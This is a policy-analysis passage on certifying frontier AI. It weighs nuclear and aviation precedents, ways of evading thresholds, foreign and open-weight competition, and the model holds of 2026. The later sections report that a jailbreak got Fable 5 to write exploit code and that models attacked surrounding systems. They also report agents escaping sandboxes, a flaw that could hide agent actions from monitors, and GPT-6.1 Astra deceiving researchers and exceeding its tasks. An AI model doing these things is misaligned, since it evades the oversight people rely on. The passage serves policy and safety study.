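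European companies had lobbied for this, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them asked for a two-year pause in the Act. But the European Commission's main reason was that the standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The law also left in place most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include the frontier models that people want most. If demand were the main cause, those duties should have been among the first cut.

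The EU postponed companies' duties rather than hold the companies back until the standards were ready. If an American certification law took effect before anyone had written a workable standard, Congress would face the same choice, under at least as much pressure to let companies proceed.

### When rules stayed strict

Strict nuclear licensing lasted for decades after Three Mile Island, but few companies were asking to build reactors. American electricity consumption barely grew between 2007 and 2021, and cheap gas made new reactors unattractive. Low demand made the strict rules easy to keep, so their survival is weak evidence that a slowdown can last when many companies want to build.

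The NRC licensed 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018 under the framework it adopted in 1989. Broadband Breakfast repeats a think tank's incorrect figure of only two plants. Of the 14, utilities finished two at Vogtle, abandoned two in South Carolina during construction, and never started the other ten. The licences were slow and expensive to get, but approval was not the obstacle for those ten reactors. In those years utilities wanted instead to keep their old reactors running, and the NRC was fairly accommodating, extending nearly all of those reactors' licences from 40 years to 60.

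Japan is the best evidence that rules can stay strict when demand is high. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. Japan then shut down all its reactors, set up a new regulator with tougher standards, and paid heavily for imported gas. By the end of 2025, only 14 of its 33 usable reactors had restarted. The new standards, local opposition and lawsuits kept some of the others closed. Demand did eventually have an effect. After energy prices jumped in 2022, Japan allowed reactors to run for longer than 60 years.

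Regulators likewise grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months even though airlines had ordered thousands. A visible disaster can outweigh demand, sometimes for more than a decade. The nuclear record suggests that without such a disaster, strict rules are secure mainly while demand for what they restrict is low.

### How long a strict AI rule might last

An AI certification law would take effect when demand for the product was already strong, whereas nuclear power lacked such demand for 40 years. Businesses and hundreds of millions of people already use frontier models, so complaints about a slow regulator would begin almost at once. AI companies have already dropped some of their voluntary safety commitments under competitive pressure. Their need for electricity has helped loosen another industry's rules, and they would have even more reason to seek changes to rules that delayed their own products.

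If AI followed the nuclear pattern, legislators would still call the process "certification" but change how it worked. They would first set deadlines, then narrow the expert reviews and add a separate route for models the military had already approved. Radiation dose limits, which rest on decades of measurement, have held up best of the nuclear rules. An AI regulator would have no comparable measurements to cite when a president asked it to relax a limit on catastrophic risk.

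High demand also makes a better-staffed regulator worth paying for, which could speed up reviews without weakening standards. If a model would earn $10 billion a year, a 90-day wait costs its developer about $2.5 billion, while the NRC's annual budget is around $1 billion. Developers could pay for far more reviewers than the NRC has and still come out ahead if that shortened the wait by a couple of months. The nuclear case is discouraging because the government let hundreds of reviewers go even though it wanted faster reviews.

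Even a rule that Congress soon relaxed could slow AI considerably. Suppose Congress imposes the earlier example's one-year wait between models and repeals it after three years. The wait cuts progress from 14 points a year to 4.7, so by the repeal the best model would have gained 14 points instead of 42. The 28-point gap equals two years of progress at today's pace, and it would remain after the repeal unless developers caught up using better chips and research accumulated in the meantime.

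## Whether developers could evade the rules or work could move elsewhere

The slowdown would be that large only if the rule covered everyone who can build a frontier model. Some developers might evade the rule by arranging their work so that it isn't covered, and some work might be displaced to companies and countries outside the rule. Congress can stop many kinds of evasion by amending the law, but displacement is harder to prevent because Congress can't change other countries' laws.

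### Three ways to stay outside a rule

One way to avoid the rules is to train a model with less computing power than the legal threshold, which is 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index and Grok 4 scored 147, so Moonshot matched xAI's result with about 1% of the computing power. Even GPT-5 may fall below the threshold, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, although Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

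Moonshot was probably just saving money. But if training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ next year, and its developer would escape the law without trying. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends thresholds because governments often learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it. He expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few developers. Raising it keeps the burden low but also exempts models as capable as the ones that originally worried legislators.

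Adding a second test can make the rules harder to evade. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes covering any model that exceeds a limit on size or computing power, or that its developer expects to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, admits that capabilities are hard to predict. Anthropic's framework also considers a developer's revenue and research spending, which are harder to disguise.

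A developer can also use a model internally and never release it, which is legal if the law restricts only release, as some of the bills do. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. If the regulator were slow enough, a developer might use a model internally for a year or more before launch. It would lose sales of the model, but it could still sell software or drug designs that the model had produced.

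A rule requiring approval before training is harder to evade because training needs so many chips. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send random chips a cryptographic challenge, and a late reply suggests the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. Such checks might find a secret model, but they wouldn't show what a company does with a model it has declared.

Developers' remaining option is to get their models into a lighter legal category, such as research models, specialised models or minor updates. PauseAI warns of "strong incentives to stretch the definition of 'narrow' AI". Some categories would be dangerous even if nobody stretched them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a compulsory law had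 the same exemption, a developer could skip the review by giving its model away, even though that is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

### Home-built aircraft

Aviation has had a lighter category of certification for more than 70 years. Americans who build their own aircraft need only an FAA inspection and an experimental certificate, not a type certificate. The experimental certificate usually requires 25 to 40 hours of test flying. Builders must be working for education or recreation and must do most of the work themselves (the "51% rule"). Companies sell kits with the rest of the work already done.

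The FAA estimates from its surveys that the number of active home-built aircraft rose from about 9,300 in 1995 to about 19,800 in 2005. The rest of the private and business fleet grew by about 14% over the same period. By 2011 owners had registered about 33,000 home-built aircraft. One kit maker let buyers do their share of the work in about two weeks at its factory. In 2008 the FAA temporarily stopped evaluating new kits because it worried that commercial shops were doing too much of the building.

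The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found that in 2011 home-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet but had 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal ones. Compared with the other aircraft in the fleet, the rate of fatal accidents per aircraft was

(21 ÷ 10) ÷ (79 ÷ 90) ≈ 2.4 times as high.

The difference was larger per hour flown, since home-built aircraft fly less. The missing certificate explains only part of the difference, because many of the accidents happened early in an aircraft's life or when a pilot was new to it, and pilots can make the same mistakes in a certified aircraft. But more than half of the home-built aircraft in the 2011 accidents belonged to people who had bought them used, so an exemption meant for people who learn by building had come to cover many who hadn't built their aircraft.

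Home-built aircraft did not undermine the certification of airliners, because their owners may not carry paying passengers. An AI law could similarly exempt research models as long as nobody sells access to them. That condition would limit the use of a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not of an open-weight model, because the developer can't control what people do with their copies.

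### What replaced nuclear power

The history of nuclear power shows that displacement can do harm. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two nuclear plants because of safety problems that regulators had been pressing it to fix. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced nearly all of the lost electricity, and that babies born near the coal plants afterwards weighed less on average.

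Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data and machine learning to estimate what each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the nuclear power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from air pollution, which they estimated killed about 1,100 more people a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the total to €3–8 billion a year but still attributed most of it to deaths from pollution. In both versions, the estimated cost was far greater than the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

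The large amount of wind and solar power Germany was also building doesn't justify the policy, because it could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running.

The harm was so large because coal is much more dangerous than nuclear power. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, compared with 2.8 for gas and about 0.05 for nuclear power. At those rates, replacing a large reactor that produces 8 terawatt-hours a year kills about 200 more people each year if coal takes its place, and about 22 more if gas does. Whether displacement would make AI more dangerous likewise depends on whether anyone else can do the work and, if so, who takes it over.

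### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It has also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The open-weight and Chinese models in these comparisons are largely the same, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

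The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made a narrower comparison, testing only hacking skills. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from February 2026, but on a long simulated attack it only matched one from November 2025. AISI cautioned that the result didn't show whether open models would match the big jump that closed models made in April. So far they seem to be struggling to match it, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October.

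Public tests may also make the followers look better than they are. Z.ai claimed that the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an unpublished programming test in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

These figures all measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, which can differ a lot from how long the followers will take to get to where the leaders are now. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 four to five months behind but expected Chinese developers to need about nine to 11 months to match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's numbers show the same difference, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, not four. The likely reason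 is that the leaders had just improved unusually fast.

### How long one country could hold back

Suppose that the followers are 8 points behind and gain f points a year, while a strict law in the leading country holds its developers to l points a year. The followers draw level after

8 ÷ (f − l) years.

If the law has no effect on the followers, f stays at 14. But the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, which implies that Chinese developers would gain only 8 points a year by themselves. The last column of the table adds three-sevenths of the leaders' yearly gain to those 8 points, which makes 14 at today's pace. The rates for the two waits assume that developers can't build the next model while they wait.

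| Rule in the leading country | Leaders' points a year | Time to catch up if followers keep their pace | Time to catch up if followers depend on leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 0 | 7 months | 1 year |
| One-year wait for each model | 4.7 | 10 months | 1.5 years |
| Limit of 7 points a year | 7 | 14 months | 2 years |
| 90-day wait for each model | 9.4 | 21 months | 3 years |

There are good reasons to expect followers to slow down. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with so much less can make their own discoveries, copy those of other companies, or train on the outputs of better models. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several competitors built one within months. In an earlier case, about 4 billion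 tokens (words or word fragments) were enough to pass on many of one model's abilities to another, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude. Epoch AI guesses that training on such outputs can reduce the computing power needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers so closely. It concludes that the US could slow down alone without losing its lead, at least under limits on computing power or longer delays before release. A complete halt is different because Chinese developers could still copy American models already on sale. They might catch up quickly and slow down only when they had nothing left to learn from, so the last column may be too optimistic about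 a halt.

Even if followers took the lead, some slowdown would remain. At today's pace, the best score in the world would rise 28 points over two years. If the US halted and followers kept gaining 14 points a year, their best score after two years would be 20 points above today's best, about seven months behind where the world would otherwise have been. If they gained only 8 points a year, it would be 8 points above today's best.

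If a rule restricts only release, followers could overtake the American models on sale much sooner. After a one-year review, approved American models would be 14 points behind their developers' best models, and so 6 points behind open-weight models if those had kept their pace. ChinaTalk expects followers to slow down as well, because they can't learn from a model nobody has released. It argues that if learning from American models saves followers six months, a six-month hold would delay them by roughly six months too. That assumes nobody steals the unreleased models or passes on how they work.

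Holding back a release also leaves defenders less time to prepare. AISI regards the gap in hacking skills as a chance for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. If the gap is four to seven months and certification kept those models from defenders for three, they would have one to four months left. A regulator could avoid most of this loss by letting defenders use the model during the review.

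### Large markets and scarce chips

Developers gain little by moving abroad if the rule applies to everything sold in the country. Airbus designs its aircraft in Europe but must satisfy the FAA before American airlines can fly them. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022. In 2025 the head of EASA, the European regulator, expected European approval to take another three to six years, and the manufacturer can't sell the plane to European airlines until it is approved.

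Mutual recognition makes it easier for companies that comply to sell in more than one market. Under an agreement in force since 2011, American and European regulators accept much of each other's work on a new aircraft and concentrate on the points where their rules differ. A manufacturer can therefore use one set of evidence to enter both markets, although foreign regulators checked more for themselves after the 737 MAX crashes. If the US and the EU recognised each other's AI approvals, developers would have a strong reason to seek approval. The two governments would first have to agree on a standard, and neither has one.

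Open-weight models weaken this leverage, because customers can run them without buying anything from the developer. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers. In a test described in the article, a website cost $48.99 to build with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. A certification law that raised American prices or delayed American models would push more companies toward Chinese models, unless it also restricted how businesses and cloud providers use uncertified models. Criminals would ignore such a restriction, though large companies would probably obey it.

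Advanced chips give governments more control. Belfield notes that many steps in making them are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers. He would let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they accept oversight. Eventually, he would also let countries import chips only if they regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard.

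Restricting chips seems to slow Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware thought Chinese models' lag behind American ones might grow to nine months if American companies also managed to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

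This control may not last. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is uncertain about later years. A chip embargo also does little about models people have already downloaded. Belfield's plan relies on access to chips as an incentive to comply, but the US currently withholds its best chips from China for military and commercial reasons. China would have little reason to adopt an American safety standard if complying wouldn't get it the chips.

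### Whether the followers are less careful

The best evidence that they are comes from tests of what their models refuse to do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to write working attacks when asked to do so as part of a technical task. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. An article in Just Security calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" based on five CAISI reports. Its author wants the US to "degrade China's AI developers", but the joint test with the British institute makes it harder to dismiss the findings as American bias.

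Even a careful developer has little control over an open-weight model once it is released. AISI explains that users who have the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can't monitor or ban those users. This also applies to the open-weight models that OpenAI and Google have released, so the danger comes from releasing the weights, regardless of the developer's nationality.

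Refusals are weak evidence of how carefully a company guards against losing control of its models. The Future of Life Institute's panel assessed companies' precautions more broadly in December 2025, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D−. But xAI and Meta also got a D, so some of the less careful companies behind the leaders are American and would be covered by an American law. OpenAI, which shared the top grade, was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

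Weaker safeguards have led to limited damage so far partly because the models that have them are also less capable. In the joint test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. A law that held back only American developers would gradually remove the protection this gap provides.

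How much less careful the followers would have to be for the law to backfire depends on how much work moves. Suppose that certification halves the risk from the work it covers but shifts a fifth of all frontier work to developers it doesn't reach. If their work is k times as risky as the average was before the law, the total risk changes from 1 to

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × k),

which is an increase only if k is more than 3. For coal and nuclear power, the equivalent ratio was about 500. Nobody has measured it for AI, and counting refusals can't show whether it is above or below 3.

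## How long frontier models were held back in 2026, and why the holds ended

Nobody has tried aviation-style certification on a frontier model, but in 2026 the US government and the two leading developers held models back several times for safety or security reasons. Most of these holds lasted less than a month. The longest wait that can be dated from public information was about seven weeks, between OpenAI scrapping a model in late September and releasing its successor.

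| Model or work | Who held it back | Standard | What the hold covered | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | None published | Use by foreign nationals, and in practice by everyone | 18 days, 12–30 June | A new filter, government testing and promises of closer cooperation |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None published | Release beyond about 20 partners | 13 days, 26 June–9 July | More testing, changes by OpenAI and a government green light |
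| OpenAI's training, summer | OpenAI | Its own new security and alignment requirements | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Its own rules on dangerous capabilities | Release and parts of development | 27 days, 7 August–3 September | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
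| Anthropic's higher-risk training | Anthropic | Its own judgement | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer | Unclear |
| OpenAI's training, September | OpenAI | Its own security requirements | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs and a block on internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its own tests of whether the model keeps to its instructions | Release | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |

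### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. The US government imposed the export controls three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

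The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. It adds that government testers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if this account is right, the original danger was small.

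The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. A rule that withdrew any model with a known jailbreak would therefore be, in effect, a pause.

Officials settled for much less than perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. None of this ruled out other jailbreaks of Fable. Nobody published the standard, so it is impossible to say whether officials lowered it or had never wanted perfect resistance.

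The role of commercial pressure is also unclear. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors and technology executives warned that the hold would help Chinese competitors. The filter and the warnings came in the same two weeks, and either could have persuaded the government to end the hold. It was much shorter than the 45 days a provisional emergency order could last under the FRONTIER Act.

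### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

While Fable was still off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI assessed the model as below its "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

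OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company accepted the arrangement because it saw this as the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement the default, partly because security teams would have to wait for the best tools. Approval came on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reports Sam Altman saying that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials, so the government did gain something from the delay.

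### Why critics call it licensing

In both cases the government did much of what a licensing agency does, but no statute set out the process. The Center for American Progress argues that officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The Fable controls came ten days after President Trump's June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick himself used the language of licensing, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

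OpenAI could in theory have refused the White House's request. But the request came while government orders were keeping its main competitor's best models unavailable, and the Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI inferred that it could face similar orders if it refused. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, likewise calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

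The critics object mainly to the secrecy. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration, under secret rules, gives one party's national committee a new model before an election and refuses it to the other. The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants any restriction to come with public disclosure and access to the courts.

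"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. Customers needed government clearance, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report, and OpenAI waited for permission to sell more widely. The label fits the August delay to GPT-6 Astra less well, because OpenAI began that delay itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

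Even the June holds fell far short of certification. They may have been shorter because there were no published requirements, so officials could accept whatever seemed good enough. An aviation regulator that found the evidence for a flight-control program inadequate would break its own rules by approving the program anyway.

### OpenAI stops and restarts its training

OpenAI's first training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The company stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations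 continued. Product work also continued, according to Fortune (2026).

Astra's delay overlapped with this pause but had a different cause. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level, but that its safeguards made it safe enough to release.

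OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

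These are big improvements, but they are far from aviation-grade. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreaks, so OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to stop what gets through. The perfect score on the second test is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say how many times it ran the test. By the 3/p rule, 300 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, and only in situations like those tested.

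OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. The 27 days since the August announcement may overstate the delay, because OpenAI had not given a release date before then. But only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, so everyone else waited longer for that use. Similarly, the general public had no access to Mythos 5 before or after the export controls. In both cases, the restriction on who could use the most dangerous abilities lasted longer than the hold on the model.

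The second training pause began in late September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

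The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to resume, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which needs the regulator's agreement before it returns a grounded aircraft to service.

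### The model that never came out

GPT-6.1 Astra was the closest thing to a failed certification. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help. OpenAI cancelled it because, in internal tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

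GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade than they would have with an October release. They had other new models in the meantime. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in late September, around the time it was pausing its training, and a training pause does not delay models that are already finished.

The cancellation is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned product because of a safety test, even under heavy competitive pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled the replacement days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI rushed the new model. But OpenAI both wanted the money and decided whether the model had passed, a conflict of interest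 that outside certification is supposed to remove.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, and removed its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argues in the new version that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

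Here a company is making the displacement argument about itself. The argument could be correct if the work moved to sufficiently careless developers. But every developer can say the same about its competitors, so the argument better supports a law that binds them all.

Critics see the change as part of a pattern. ARI says that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. On this reading, a voluntary pledge to pause offers little assurance, because a company can withdraw the pledge before having to act on it.

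Events since then fit neither side's account perfectly. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, although it no longer had a general pledge to do so. By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had found that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. A company may well stop for a few weeks to fix a security problem it has just found in its own operations. The old pledge covered a much more expensive halt, which would last until the company had adequate safeguards, however long that took and whatever its competitors did.

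### Lost days and rivals' gains

OpenAI's two pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. If all its progress had stopped on those days, a yearly gain of 14 points on Epoch AI's index would have fallen to about 13. The true loss could be larger, because the biggest training run waited longer, or smaller, because a lot of other research continued. Customers would have struggled to notice it, because OpenAI kept releasing models: GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra 56 days later and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that.

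The safeguards may end up costing more time than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power on top of the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company could therefore do only

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

as much of that work as before. This applies only to the work that needs monitoring, and OpenAI can buy more chips, but the cost continues after training restarts.

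Each hold that ended did so after the developer did something it already knew how to do, such as training a filter, isolating a network or repairing a configuration error. No developer yet knows how to meet an aviation-grade standard, which is the main reason these cases can't be used to predict how long a hold under one would last. The cases suggest that officials and companies look for a standard they can meet soon, but there are only seven, all within about six months and involving the same two companies.

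The holds were also too short to test the fear about rivals. In the 18 days that Fable was unavailable, a Chinese developer improving by 14 points a year would have gained about 0.7 points, less than a tenth of the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models. The investors' warning was therefore exaggerated for a hold that short, though it would be reasonable for a complete halt of seven months or more.
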